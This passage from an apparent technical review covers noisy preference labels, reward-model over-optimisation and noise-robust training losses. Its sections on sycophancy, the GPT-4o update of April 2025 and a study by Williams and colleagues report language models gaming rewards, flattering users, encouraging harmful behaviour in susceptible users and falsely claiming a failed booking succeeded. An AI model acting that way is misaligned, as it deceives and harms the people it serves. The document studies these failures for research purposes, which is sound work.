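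Among pairs where all eight reward models and most annotators disagreed with the label, the researchers attributed 64% of the conflicts to mislabelling. Even if that share held for every pair where all eight models disagreed with the label, mislabelled pairs would make up about 4.5% of the dataset, far less than the 25.8% that the committee flagged. Where the three annotators disagreed with each other, only 2% of cases involved mislabelling. Most of the rest involved personal taste, different criteria or different standards for what was good enough. In other cases both responses were bad, and the original format had forced people to pick one.

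Disagreements in other datasets have similarly varied causes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found conflicting preferences in 39% of pairs in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2. Among the conflicts they examined, length was a factor in 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and unclear prompts were a factor in 20% and 22%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites these findings as evidence that fewer than a quarter of disagreements are pure annotation error.

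The analysis can't really establish that figure. Its ten categories describe differences between prompts and responses, such as length, format or factual mistakes, and none covers a careless click. Two responses nearly always differ in some way that could explain a disagreement, even if one annotator pressed the wrong button.

Standard reward models handle real disagreement between annotators badly. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict average HelpSteer2 scores. When annotators agreed on the better response, the model's scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points. When some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, the gap was still 1.34, compared with 0.86 when most annotators called the pair a tie. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models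 learn irrelevant features such as text format, much as Wu's swapped labels increased the influence of length.

Whether a label is wrong also depends on whose preferences the model is meant to learn. *CleanRM* gives an example in which one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy. It assumes that the true preference is for practical help, so a label from someone who values empathy counts as noise. A reward model personalised to that person should learn from that label. A developer who used a committee of shared reward models to clean Ben's data would mainly remove the choices that set him apart from other users.

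### What the theory guarantees

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove conditions under which a language model trained with some labels flipped will still rank new pairs correctly. Their theorem covers DPO and several related methods. It assumes two kinds of example, whose correct answers are opposite. The model represents each example as a direction in d-dimensional space, and each kind clusters around its own direction, with γ measuring how tightly. Each label flips independently with probability ε, and training stops after a limited number of steps, before the loss has fallen far.

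With N labels, the flip rate must be no higher than

1/2 − C × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N)

where C is a constant. If the clusters also point in sufficiently different directions, then with high probability the share of new examples that the model gets wrong is at most

c × exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

where c is another constant. The flip rate doesn't appear in the second formula, so below the limit the guarantee is as strong with many flips as with none.

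The theorem doesn't specify the constants, but setting both to 1 gives a sense of scale. If γ is 1, the theorem would allow a flip rate of up to 25% for 1,000 labels and 41% for 10,000. With 512 dimensions, the bound on the error rate would be almost zero when γ is 1, but 47% when γ is 1/8, which is hardly better than guessing.

Im and Li tested the theory by training Llama 3.1 8B on statements that did or did not express a given behaviour, with 0% to 50% of the labels flipped. When the model's representations of the two groups were far apart, accuracy held up well as more labels were flipped. For "desire to remove safety precautions", a behaviour with less separation, accuracy soon began to fall almost linearly. Results were similar for a second kind of noise, in which people are unsure and each label follows the Bradley–Terry model with reduced margins.

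The guarantee covers which answer ranks higher but doesn't limit how much the margins shrink. It also depends heavily on the flips being independent. Im and Li say that if the flip rate varies between examples, the theorem applies with the average rate. This can't hold in general if the rate depends on content. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of example, with 60% of labels wrong for the first kind and none wrong for the second. The average flip rate is 30%, but a model free to fit the first kind separately will learn the wrong answer for it however much data it has, because most of those labels favour the wrong answer.

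A single user's data may not meet the theorem's other conditions either. The theorem requires at least 25 labels, more than many users will give. Two drafts of the same email are also likely to be much closer together in the model's representations than statements that do and do not express a particular behaviour. This would raise the number of labels needed, which grows at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²).

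## What happens when a system is optimised on a faulty reward

A reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs is weak evidence of its accuracy on the responses it scores highest, which are the ones optimisation favours. Some of these responses score highly because they are good, and others because the reward model overrates them. The more strongly a developer selects for high scores, the more the overrated responses matter.

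### The best of 16 responses

Suppose the score of each response is its true value to Ana plus an error. Value and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning response scores

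1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50

Value and error contribute equally to the variance of the scores, so on average each contributes 1.25 to the winning score. Ana therefore gains 1.25 in value, compared with the 1.77 she would gain with a perfect reward model. If the error's variance were 4, the proxy reward would rise by 3.95 and the value by only 0.79.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the general rule that true value rises by a fraction of the proxy gain, equal to value's share of the proxy's variance. Under this rule, the scores overstate the improvement, but stronger selection never makes the responses worse. In their experiments, stronger selection eventually did make them worse, so at least some real errors must behave differently from what the rule assumes.

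### Errors that a system can produce at will

Now suppose the error is flattery, so the score is quality plus flattery. Before optimisation, quality and flattery follow the same bell curves as above. A flattery level of 0 suits Ana best, and a level of f reduces the value she gets by f²/4.

Best-of-16 still works fairly well here, raising value by about 0.95, because the most flattering of 16 ordinary responses isn't extremely flattering. Training is riskier because it changes what the language model writes. The best solution for a penalty of strength β raises average quality and average flattery by 1/β each.

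| β | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in value if flattery is harmless | Gain in value if flattery costs f²/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 5 | −1.25 |

The proxy reward rises with every row of the table, while the value in the last column peaks and then falls below its starting point.

An error that affects only one response is hard for a language model to exploit in training, because it doesn't help predict which other responses the reward model will overrate. Errors that reward a general feature, such as flattery or length, are easier to exploit because the feature can raise the score on almost any prompt. Carla's false weight on conciseness is an error of this kind, since a language model can shorten any answer. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to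 give apologies high scores. The language model kept apologising until the training run collapsed.

### Scaling laws for over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels. They then optimised against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. If d is the square root of the KL distance between the optimised and original language models, the gold score followed

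d(a − b·d) for best-of-N

d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the reward model and its data. The flattery example has the first form, with a = 1 and b = 1/4, since d there equals 1/β. Having fitted the best-of-N formula on up to 1,000 responses, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more labels reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy reward models hardly beat chance, which is another reason why personalised models learn most of their structure from other users' data. A KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as early stopping.

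In this set-up the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that the set-up leaves out a second source of over-optimisation, the mismatch between people's labels and what they want. Context effects are part of that mismatch, so the measured curves probably understate over-optimisation for a reward model trained on one person's choices.

DPO follows the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

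Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, studied a different fault, inconsistency in the reward model rather than in the people who label. They paired similar questions that need different answers, such as the primary colours in additive and in subtractive colour models, and checked whether the reward model preferred the correct answer to each question. It did so 53.6% of the time, compared with 82.8% for a majority vote of three of the researchers.

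Two chatbots were then trained, one with this kind of reward model and the other with a reward model that had also been trained on such contrasts. Raters' average score for usefulness rose from 50.9% with the first chatbot to 57.8% with the second, while relevance and factual accuracy barely changed. The extra training also raised the reward models' consistency by over ten points but their accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by only one point, so the usual test would have missed most of the improvement.

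### How much optimisation the labels can support

More recent work asks how far a developer can safely optimise with a given number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward. In the simplest case, where every response is a candidate for every prompt, it is

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2M)})

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL distance the developer allows and σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. With 20 labels, the limit stops rising once K reaches 3.7, which is the distance for picking the best of about 110 responses. Optimising further can raise the proxy reward but not the limit. With 20,000 labels the limit itself is only about 70% higher.

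These figures are illustrative, because the proof treats the rewards of different responses as unrelated. A real reward model can generalise from one concise answer to others.

In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain grew roughly with √log M, as the theory predicts. The pattern held even when 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold ranking. This is reassuring about weak preferences and independent slips, but the experiments didn't test labels that systematically favour an irrelevant feature, because the flips followed the Bradley–Terry model.

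Whether selection must eventually do harm depends on which responses rank highest. The survey by Wang and colleagues reports a proof that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among responses. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) identifies an exception for problems with checkable answers. Best-of-N can keep improving even when extreme scores are common, as long as correct responses dominate at those scores.

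### How agreement gets amplified

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them when they are wrong, is the best-studied example of such a feature. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for how best-of-N changes the share of responses that agree with a user's false belief:

change = N × Cov(agreement, U^(N−1))

Agreement is 1 if a response agrees with the user and 0 otherwise, and U is the share of the model's responses that score no higher than that response. Raising U to a high power puts most of the weight on the top-scoring responses. Suppose 20% of all responses agree with the user, but 60% of the top-scoring 5% do. Best-of-16 then returns an agreeing response 41% of the time, and best-of-64 58% of the time. This can happen even if responses that correct the user have a higher average reward.

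Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, so optimisation strengthened whichever tendency the reward already favoured.

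People seem to favour responses that validate them only weakly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how far responses validated the user in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, the chosen response was the more validating one in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where the user was right. This is evidence against the view that models learn to flatter because people generally like flattery.

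Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, since people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. If so, personalised reward models are especially prone to the bias, because the same person normally does both. The evidence is mixed. On invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users judge answers to their own prompts, and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, where crowd workers judged as if they had written the requests. But HH-RLHF had the larger gap overall, and the datasets differ in many other ways.

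AI judges can add a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading criteria for 20 values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness. One set rewarded responses that "validate their views". A small model trained on criteria that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values.

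### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says that OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

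The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each beneficial when considered alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy. OpenAI also said that users' ratings can favour agreeable responses. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that this was widespread.

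The tests before launch measured much the same thing as the new reward. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead based on the users' reactions. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

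The episode supports the idea that optimising for immediate approval can produce responses that users wouldn't want on reflection. We can't tell from it how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish separate tests of them. OpenAI also pooled the ratings across users, so the case isn't direct evidence about personalised rewards.

A faulty reward can still be useful. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a 2025 project in which Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict positive reactions from real users. They reported an improvement in live use, but also pressure towards reward hacking, which had to be balanced against helpfulness and safety.

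### Models that single out susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model might learn from ratings if some users reward harmful behaviour. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs or violence and approved of encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them. In another, the system tried to book a ticket and failed, but the user did not see the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

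When only 2% of the users in the first setting were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give the others appropriate advice.

Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to a harmful response, which gains 1 point of reward from each of them and loses 1 from anyone else. Giving it to everyone changes the average reward by −0.96, but giving it only to the susceptible users changes it by +0.02. The system can therefore gain reward by learning any cue that identifies those users. In this experiment the cues were character traits in the user's background information, and the result held even when those traits didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

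With 2% of users susceptible, standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks did not detect the change, and the trained model scored no differently from the original. Mixing in safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task, the language model trained this way stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

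Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with a separate model for each user. That is plausible, since a susceptible user's own model wouldn't have to pick out which users are susceptible, and no one else's ratings would correct it. But they didn't test this, and their experiments didn't involve real users, partly for ethical reasons.

Later work by Bhattacharjee and colleagues supports a milder version of the concern. They gave 14 language models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a message from that user designed to elicit agreement. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference. The models had not been trained on the user's ratings, so the effect doesn't depend on a personalised reward, but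 such a reward could add to it.

### A loop with one person in it

With a personalised system, the responses Ana sees today can influence the choices that retrain her reward model tomorrow.

| Link in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A person's choices favour a feature they don't value | Observed in pooled data, though the preference for unwarranted agreement is weak and varies |
| The reward model learns to reward the feature | Observed in pooled reward models |
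| Optimisation makes the feature more common | Observed with best-of-N, and with training on simulated users |
| The responses change the person | Observed for feelings, beliefs and dependence, but not for choices between responses |
| The person's changed choices retrain the reward | Conjecture |
| The feature grows stronger with each round | Conjecture |

A small example shows what the last step depends on. Carla has no view on length, but by chance her first labels give concise responses a weight of 0.2. With β at 0.25, the share of concise responses she sees rises from 50% to 69%. Suppose people come to like what they are used to, so that her preference, in log-odds, becomes

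k × (share of concise responses − 0.5)

The developers then refit the reward to her new choices, ignoring chance errors, and optimise the original language model again. If k is 0.5, her weight falls to 0.10, then 0.05, and continues towards zero. If k is 2, it rises to 0.38, then 0.64, and settles near 0.96. For small weights, each round multiplies the weight by k/(4β), so a weaker penalty makes the weight more likely to grow from round to round. Because the final reward model would predict Carla's choices accurately, testing its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

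Nobody has measured k. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews controlled studies lasting three to twelve weeks, whose outcomes include loneliness, dependence and how people see their relationships. It also cites evidence that chatbots can change opinions and goals, and calls for datasets that follow users for much longer. The stable wishes in *PRISM-X* suggest that some preferences resist change, but its participants weren't using a system that kept retraining on their choices.

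Retraining can also correct errors. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into n rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by b·d·log n. This assumes that a and b stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up. Fresh labels help because people can mark down responses that the previous reward model overrated. The calculation also assumes that people's standards don't change. If Ana has grown used to flattering responses, her choices will confirm the reward model's high scores for flattery instead of correcting them.

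The person using the system may not notice that it flatters her. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people worked on problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, and only seven noticed a difference and described it in terms related to sycophancy. Some blamed themselves, including one participant who thought they had done worse with the highly sycophantic chatbot because they had asked uninformed questions.

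Knowing that a chatbot may be sycophantic helps users but may not be enough to protect them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates perfectly rational users whose confidence in a false belief can grow as a chatbot validates it. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic spiralled much less often and quickly grew suspicious of an extremely sycophantic one, but some still became convinced of something false. Each simulation fixed the chatbot's rate of sycophancy, so the model covers how responses change a user's beliefs but not how the user's reactions retrain the system.

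## Training methods that allow for wrong labels

A developer can correct for wrong labels without knowing which ones are wrong. If the errors are random and the developer knows how often labels are flipped, changing the loss function cancels the errors' average effect. Newer methods try to estimate this flip rate from the data or to identify the wrong labels. Most of these methods are meant for pooled datasets with tens of thousands of labels, and their assumptions often fit one person's choices badly.

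### Cancelling errors on average

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, gave a general way to correct a loss for flipped labels, and *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) applied the idea to preference pairs. With a flip rate of ε, the loss for each pair becomes

((1 − ε) × loss on the given label − ε × loss on the reversed label) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the right label is A, and write L_A and L_B for the ordinary losses on labels A and B. The data show A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε, so the corrected loss averages

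(1 − ε) × ((1 − ε)L_A − εL_B) / (1 − 2ε) + ε × ((1 − ε)L_B − εL_A) / (1 − 2ε)

The L_B terms cancel. The coefficients of L_A add up to ((1 − ε)² − ε²) / (1 − 2ε), which is 1, so the average is L_A, the loss on the right label.

The correction increases the variance of the loss. When the flip rate ε is 0.2, the given label has a weight of 1.33 and the reversed one a weight of −0.33. If the model favours A by a margin of 2, the ordinary loss is 0.13 for label A and 2.13 for label B, and the corrected losses are −0.54 and 2.79. The average of the corrected losses, weighted 80 to 20, is still 0.13, but the gap between them grows from 2 to 3.33. The flips therefore add 2.8 times as much variance as they would to the ordinary loss. At a flip rate of 40%, the weights are 3 and −2, and the flips add 25 times as much.

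Label smoothing adds the term that the corrected loss subtracts:

(1 − ε) × loss on the given label + ε × loss on the reversed label

For a pair with one label, the smoothed loss is lowest when the model gives the chosen response a probability of 1 − ε. With ε at 0.2, that is a margin of 1.39, and the loss rises at larger margins. Smoothing therefore discourages large margins, but it doesn't correct for flipped labels. If 20% of labels are flipped, a 90% preference appears as 74% in the data, and smoothing shrinks it further to 64%, or a margin of 0.59.

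The table applies both methods to Ana's ten choices between concise and long responses, with ε at 0.2.

| Concise choices out of 10 | Ordinary weight | With label smoothing | With the corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 1.61 |
| 8 | 1.39 | 0.75 | No finite weight |
| 10 | No finite weight | 1.39 | No finite weight |

No finite weight minimises the corrected loss once Ana makes eight concise choices out of ten, because someone who always wanted concise responses would produce that share if 20% of their labels flipped. Above eight, Ana is more consistent than the assumed flip rate allows, and the total loss falls without limit as the weight grows. Shrinkage towards the shared model makes the best weight finite again. With the same settings as before (a λ of 2 and a shared weight of 1), the corrected weight is 1.74 for eight concise choices and 0.84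 for six. Changing two answers therefore moves it by 0.90, compared with 0.50 for shrinkage alone.

The developer also has to choose ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that values from 5% to 20% cover most real annotation noise, but other papers put the error rate in preference datasets at 20% to 40%. The correction barely changes the loss when ε is 5%, but it would make most individual users' weights infinite at 40%.

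### Building the flips into the prediction

Another approach keeps the ordinary principle of making the recorded labels as probable as possible, but includes the flips in that probability. If the model gives the labelled response a probability of p, the loss is

−log((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p))

Three recent methods use this formula or an equivalent one, and differ mainly in where ε comes from. It treats labels that contradict the model very differently from the corrected loss. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, derive how strongly one label pulls the margin towards the labelled response under each loss. With ε at 0.2, their formulas give these values:

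| Model's probability for the labelled response | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Corrected loss | Flips in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.12 |

A label that strongly contradicts the model has the most influence under the corrected loss, but very little when the predicted probability includes the chance of a flipped label. Ignoring such a label is sensible if it was a slip, but if it was a sincere choice by someone with unusual tastes, ignoring it discards the evidence most needed to learn those tastes.

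*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single flip rate, ε, for the whole dataset and assumes that one response in each pair is truly preferred with probability 1. Under that assumption, overestimating ε does no harm, so the paper recommends setting it high enough to cover any noise there might be. This is bad advice for weak preferences, because it makes them look stronger than they are. If Ana picks concise responses 75% of the time and every label is right, an ε of 0.2 raises the model's estimate to 92%, and any ε of 0.25 or more raises it to 100%.

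They randomly flipped some of the human choices in two datasets, HH-RLHF dialogues and summaries of Reddit posts. Each reward model picked the best of 20 responses, and GPT-5 compared its pick with the language model's default response. The table shows win rates for reward models based on Llama 3.2 3B.

| Loss | Summaries, no added flips | Summaries, 40% flipped | Average over both datasets at 0%, 20% and 40% |
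|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.4% | 69.1% | 75.5% |
| Label smoothing | 80.8% | 69.9% | 75.7% |
| Corrected loss | 77.3% | 68.6% | 75.7% |
| Flips in the prediction | 82.8% | 77.5% | 79.4% |

Label smoothing and the corrected loss made almost no difference on average, although the researchers tuned each method's settings. The newer loss did better even without added flips, perhaps because the original labels already contained errors. But picking the best of 20 depends only on the order of the scores, so this test doesn't penalize a loss that turns every mild preference into a near-certainty. That exaggeration would matter a great deal when training a language model on the margins.

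### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate a reliability η for each annotator, meaning the share of that person's labels that are right. They use expectation–maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first calculates the chance that each label is right:

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

The second step trains the model with a weight of w on the given label and 1 − w on the reversed one, where w is the estimated probability that the given label is correct. It also resets η, the annotator's reliability, to the average w of their labels. For example, if η is 0.9 and the model gives the response labelled as better an 80% probability of being preferred, w is 97%. If the model gives it only 5%, w is 32%.

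Cao and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities already match people's true preferences and aren't all 50%. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could cause the method to treat wrong labels as reliable. In tests that took GPT-4o's labels as the truth and deliberately flipped some of them, the estimates closely matched the actual reliabilities.

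Another test of the method used MultiPref, which has real disagreements among 227 annotators and no added noise. It measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares responses with reference answers. Adjusted for length, the win rate of a Llama 3 model trained with DPO rose from 36.7% to 41.1%, and a Mistral model's rose from 28.8% to 31.8%.

The largest gain, from 28.5% to 35.5%, came from a dataset without annotator identities, where the method estimated a single reliability for all the labels. The gain depended on the starting value for that estimate, since 0.9 gave 35.5% while 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 each gave about 31%. The researchers compared these values on the same benchmark as the main result, so a developer who must choose one in advance would probably get a smaller gain.

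Some of the labels that the method rates as unlikely to be right are plainly wrong. One prompt asked for only a number from 1 to 14 to classify a text. Both responses gave the right number, but the chosen one went on to invent and answer further questions, some of them wrongly, while the rejected one added a short explanation. The method estimated a 3.7% chance that this label was right.

However, the method can't distinguish careless people from people with unusual preferences. Suppose the shared model gives a 95% probability that people prefer concise responses, and Ben sincerely picks long ones eight times out of ten. If his estimated reliability starts at 90% and the model stays the same, the estimate falls to 46% after one update and 22% after two, then settles at 17%. Once the estimate is below 50%, the method treats the opposite of each label as more likely to be right, so Ben's choices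 of long responses push the model towards concise ones.

On MultiPref, the learned reliability of a minority of annotators ended up much lower than that of the rest, whatever the starting value. Cao and colleagues call these annotators noisy, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement in the same dataset to individual preferences. A higher score from an AI judge can't show which explanation is right, because the judge has only one set of preferences.

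### Errors that depend on the pair

Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, gives each pair its own flip rate, the probability that its label is reversed. A small logistic regression predicts this rate from the length of the responses, how predictable their wording is to the language model, and the reward margin. Training alternates between this regression and the language model. If a pair's predicted flip rate exceeds 50%, the method treats the label as evidence for the response marked as rejected.

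The large results all come from experiments with injected noise. The researchers built a random rule from the same kinds of feature and flipped the labels of the pairs that scored highest on it. They made the test harder by letting FA-DPO use only the length features. The table gives accuracy on unflipped test pairs for Pythia, a one-billion-parameter language model.

| Method | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped | HH_Golden, 40% flipped |
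|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 51.9% | 58.6% |
| Label smoothing | 67.2% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| Corrected loss | 70.1% | 47.7% | 56.8% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 70.8% | 98.8% |

The corrected loss fails here, as the theory predicts, because a single flip rate can't repair errors concentrated in particular pairs. FA-DPO succeeds partly because the errors follow the kind of rule it is designed to detect. HH_Golden is also unusually easy. Its chosen and rejected responses differ so much that flipped pairs stand out, and ordinary DPO reaches 98.9% on the original labels. On UltraFeedback without added flips, FA-DPO gained almost five points in accuracy, but its responses won no more often than DPO's (66.9% and 67.0%).

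FA-DPO also needs a reasonable model before it can detect wrong labels. With 20% of HH_Golden's labels flipped, accuracy was 97–99% with a warm-up period for the regression before the alternation began, and 77–85% without one.

The method's features include the average length of the two responses and how much their lengths differ, but not which response is longer. The method can therefore learn that people make more mistakes when the lengths differ greatly, but it can't directly represent a tendency to record choices of the shorter response as choices of the longer one.

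### Leaving out labels that don't fit

Optimal transport is a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to match two collections of points. In May 2026, Pan and colleagues used it to decide which labels to ignore. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches labelled responses with the reward model's predictions, at a cost of

squared distance between the responses' meanings + mismatch between the label and the prediction

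A label matches well if the model predicts similar labels for similar responses. The method matches only a fraction κ of the data and leaves out the part that matches worst. In the experiments, the best κ was roughly one minus the flip rate, so the developer again needs an estimate of the noise.

SelectiveRM was tested on three datasets whose scores had been turned into high or low labels, some of which were then flipped with a probability that depended on the example. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best competing method did almost as well, with errors of 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. Each label applied to a single response, so the results don't directly show how well the method would handle wrong labels in choices between two responses.

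SelectiveRM assumes that right labels agree with their neighbours more than wrong ones do. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail when errors resemble a systematic pattern. If most labels for one kind of response are wrong in the same way, the right ones look like the exceptions. A weak preference would cause a similar problem. A version of SelectiveRM for pairs that dropped 20% of Ana's ten labels would probably drop her two choices of the long response. The remaining eight would all favour the concise response, so the fitted weight would have no finite value.

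A Bayesian reward model published in February 2026 doesn't estimate a flip rate or remove any labels. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, write the reward as

r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

where each θ measures how strongly a response shows some factor, and each Φ is that factor's weight for everyone. None of them can be negative. The model learns a probability distribution for each instead of a single value, and a penalty keeps most of them near zero. The hope is that errors and superficial patterns will seldom be strong enough to earn a factor of their own.

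With 40,000 training pairs and 25% of the labels flipped at random, this method raised a small Gemma model's accuracy on similar pairs from 66.0% to 71.8%. Label smoothing gave 65.7%. Training with this method on 1,000 pairs gave about the same RewardBench score as ordinary training on 20,000.

The method's effect on length bias is more relevant to systematic error, because nobody injected that bias. On test pairs in which the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, the method reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.488 to 0.123. Accuracy on those pairs rose only 2.7 points from the ordinary model's 33.6%, so the reward still usually favoured the wrong response. For a user like Ben, who wants long answers, removing the influence of length would also remove a genuine preference.

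### Wrong labels or a weak preference

With one person's data, it is often impossible to tell whether the labels are noisy or the preference is weak. Suppose Ana picks the concise response in 80% of pairs that all differ in the same way. All four explanations in the table predict exactly that share, so they fit her labels equally well. The last column shows how much optimisation with β = 0.25 would multiply the odds of a concise response.

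| Assumed flip rate | How often she prefers concise | Weight on conciseness | Change in odds after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 256 times |
| 10% | 87.5% | 1.95 | About 2,400 times |
| 15% | 93% | 2.56 | About 29,000 times |
| 20% | 100% | No finite weight | No limit |

More labels of the same kind would estimate the 80% more precisely but would not help choose between the rows. Any flip rate that a method reports for Ana must therefore come from another source, such as other users' data, a default setting or an assumption about how strong preferences are. A method that assumes firm preferences would count a third of the labels in Aouad and colleagues' noisy experiment as mistakes, although all were valid draws from the Bradley–Terry model.

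Varying the pairs or repeating questions can in principle help distinguish slips from weak preferences, because only slips cause as many reversals on obvious pairs as on close ones. But this takes many labels. If Ana slips 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that she labels ten obvious pairs without a slip.

Even a method with the right form can fail when there is too much noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) generated choices from a mixture of Bradley–Terry models with added noise, then tried to recover the settings behind them. This worked in most cases but failed when noise dominated or when the mixture had many components with similar scores. *ResponseRank* (2025) instead adds information about how strong each preference is, which may help estimate the rewards when choices are scarce.

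Borrowing data from other users makes the estimates steadier but risks discounting Ben's most distinctive choices. The corrected loss doesn't discount his choices more than anyone else's, because its weights don't depend on the model's predictions. With ten labels, though, its estimates are too unstable to be much use without shrinkage.

### Handling systematic error

Errors that favour one kind of response need more information than a single flip rate. The corrected loss can handle them if the developer knows the error rate in each direction. In the earlier example, Ana chose the shorter response 60% of the time, but only 42% of the labels favoured it, because 30% of those choices went into the data as choices of the longer one. The corrected losses are

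label for the shorter response: (loss on shorter − 0.3 × loss on longer) / 0.7

label for the longer response: loss on longer

Of 100 labels, 42 are for the shorter response. Together, they add a weight of 60 to "shorter" and −18 to "longer". The other 58 labels add 58 to "longer", so the totals are 60 for "shorter" and 40 for "longer", which match Ana's real preference.

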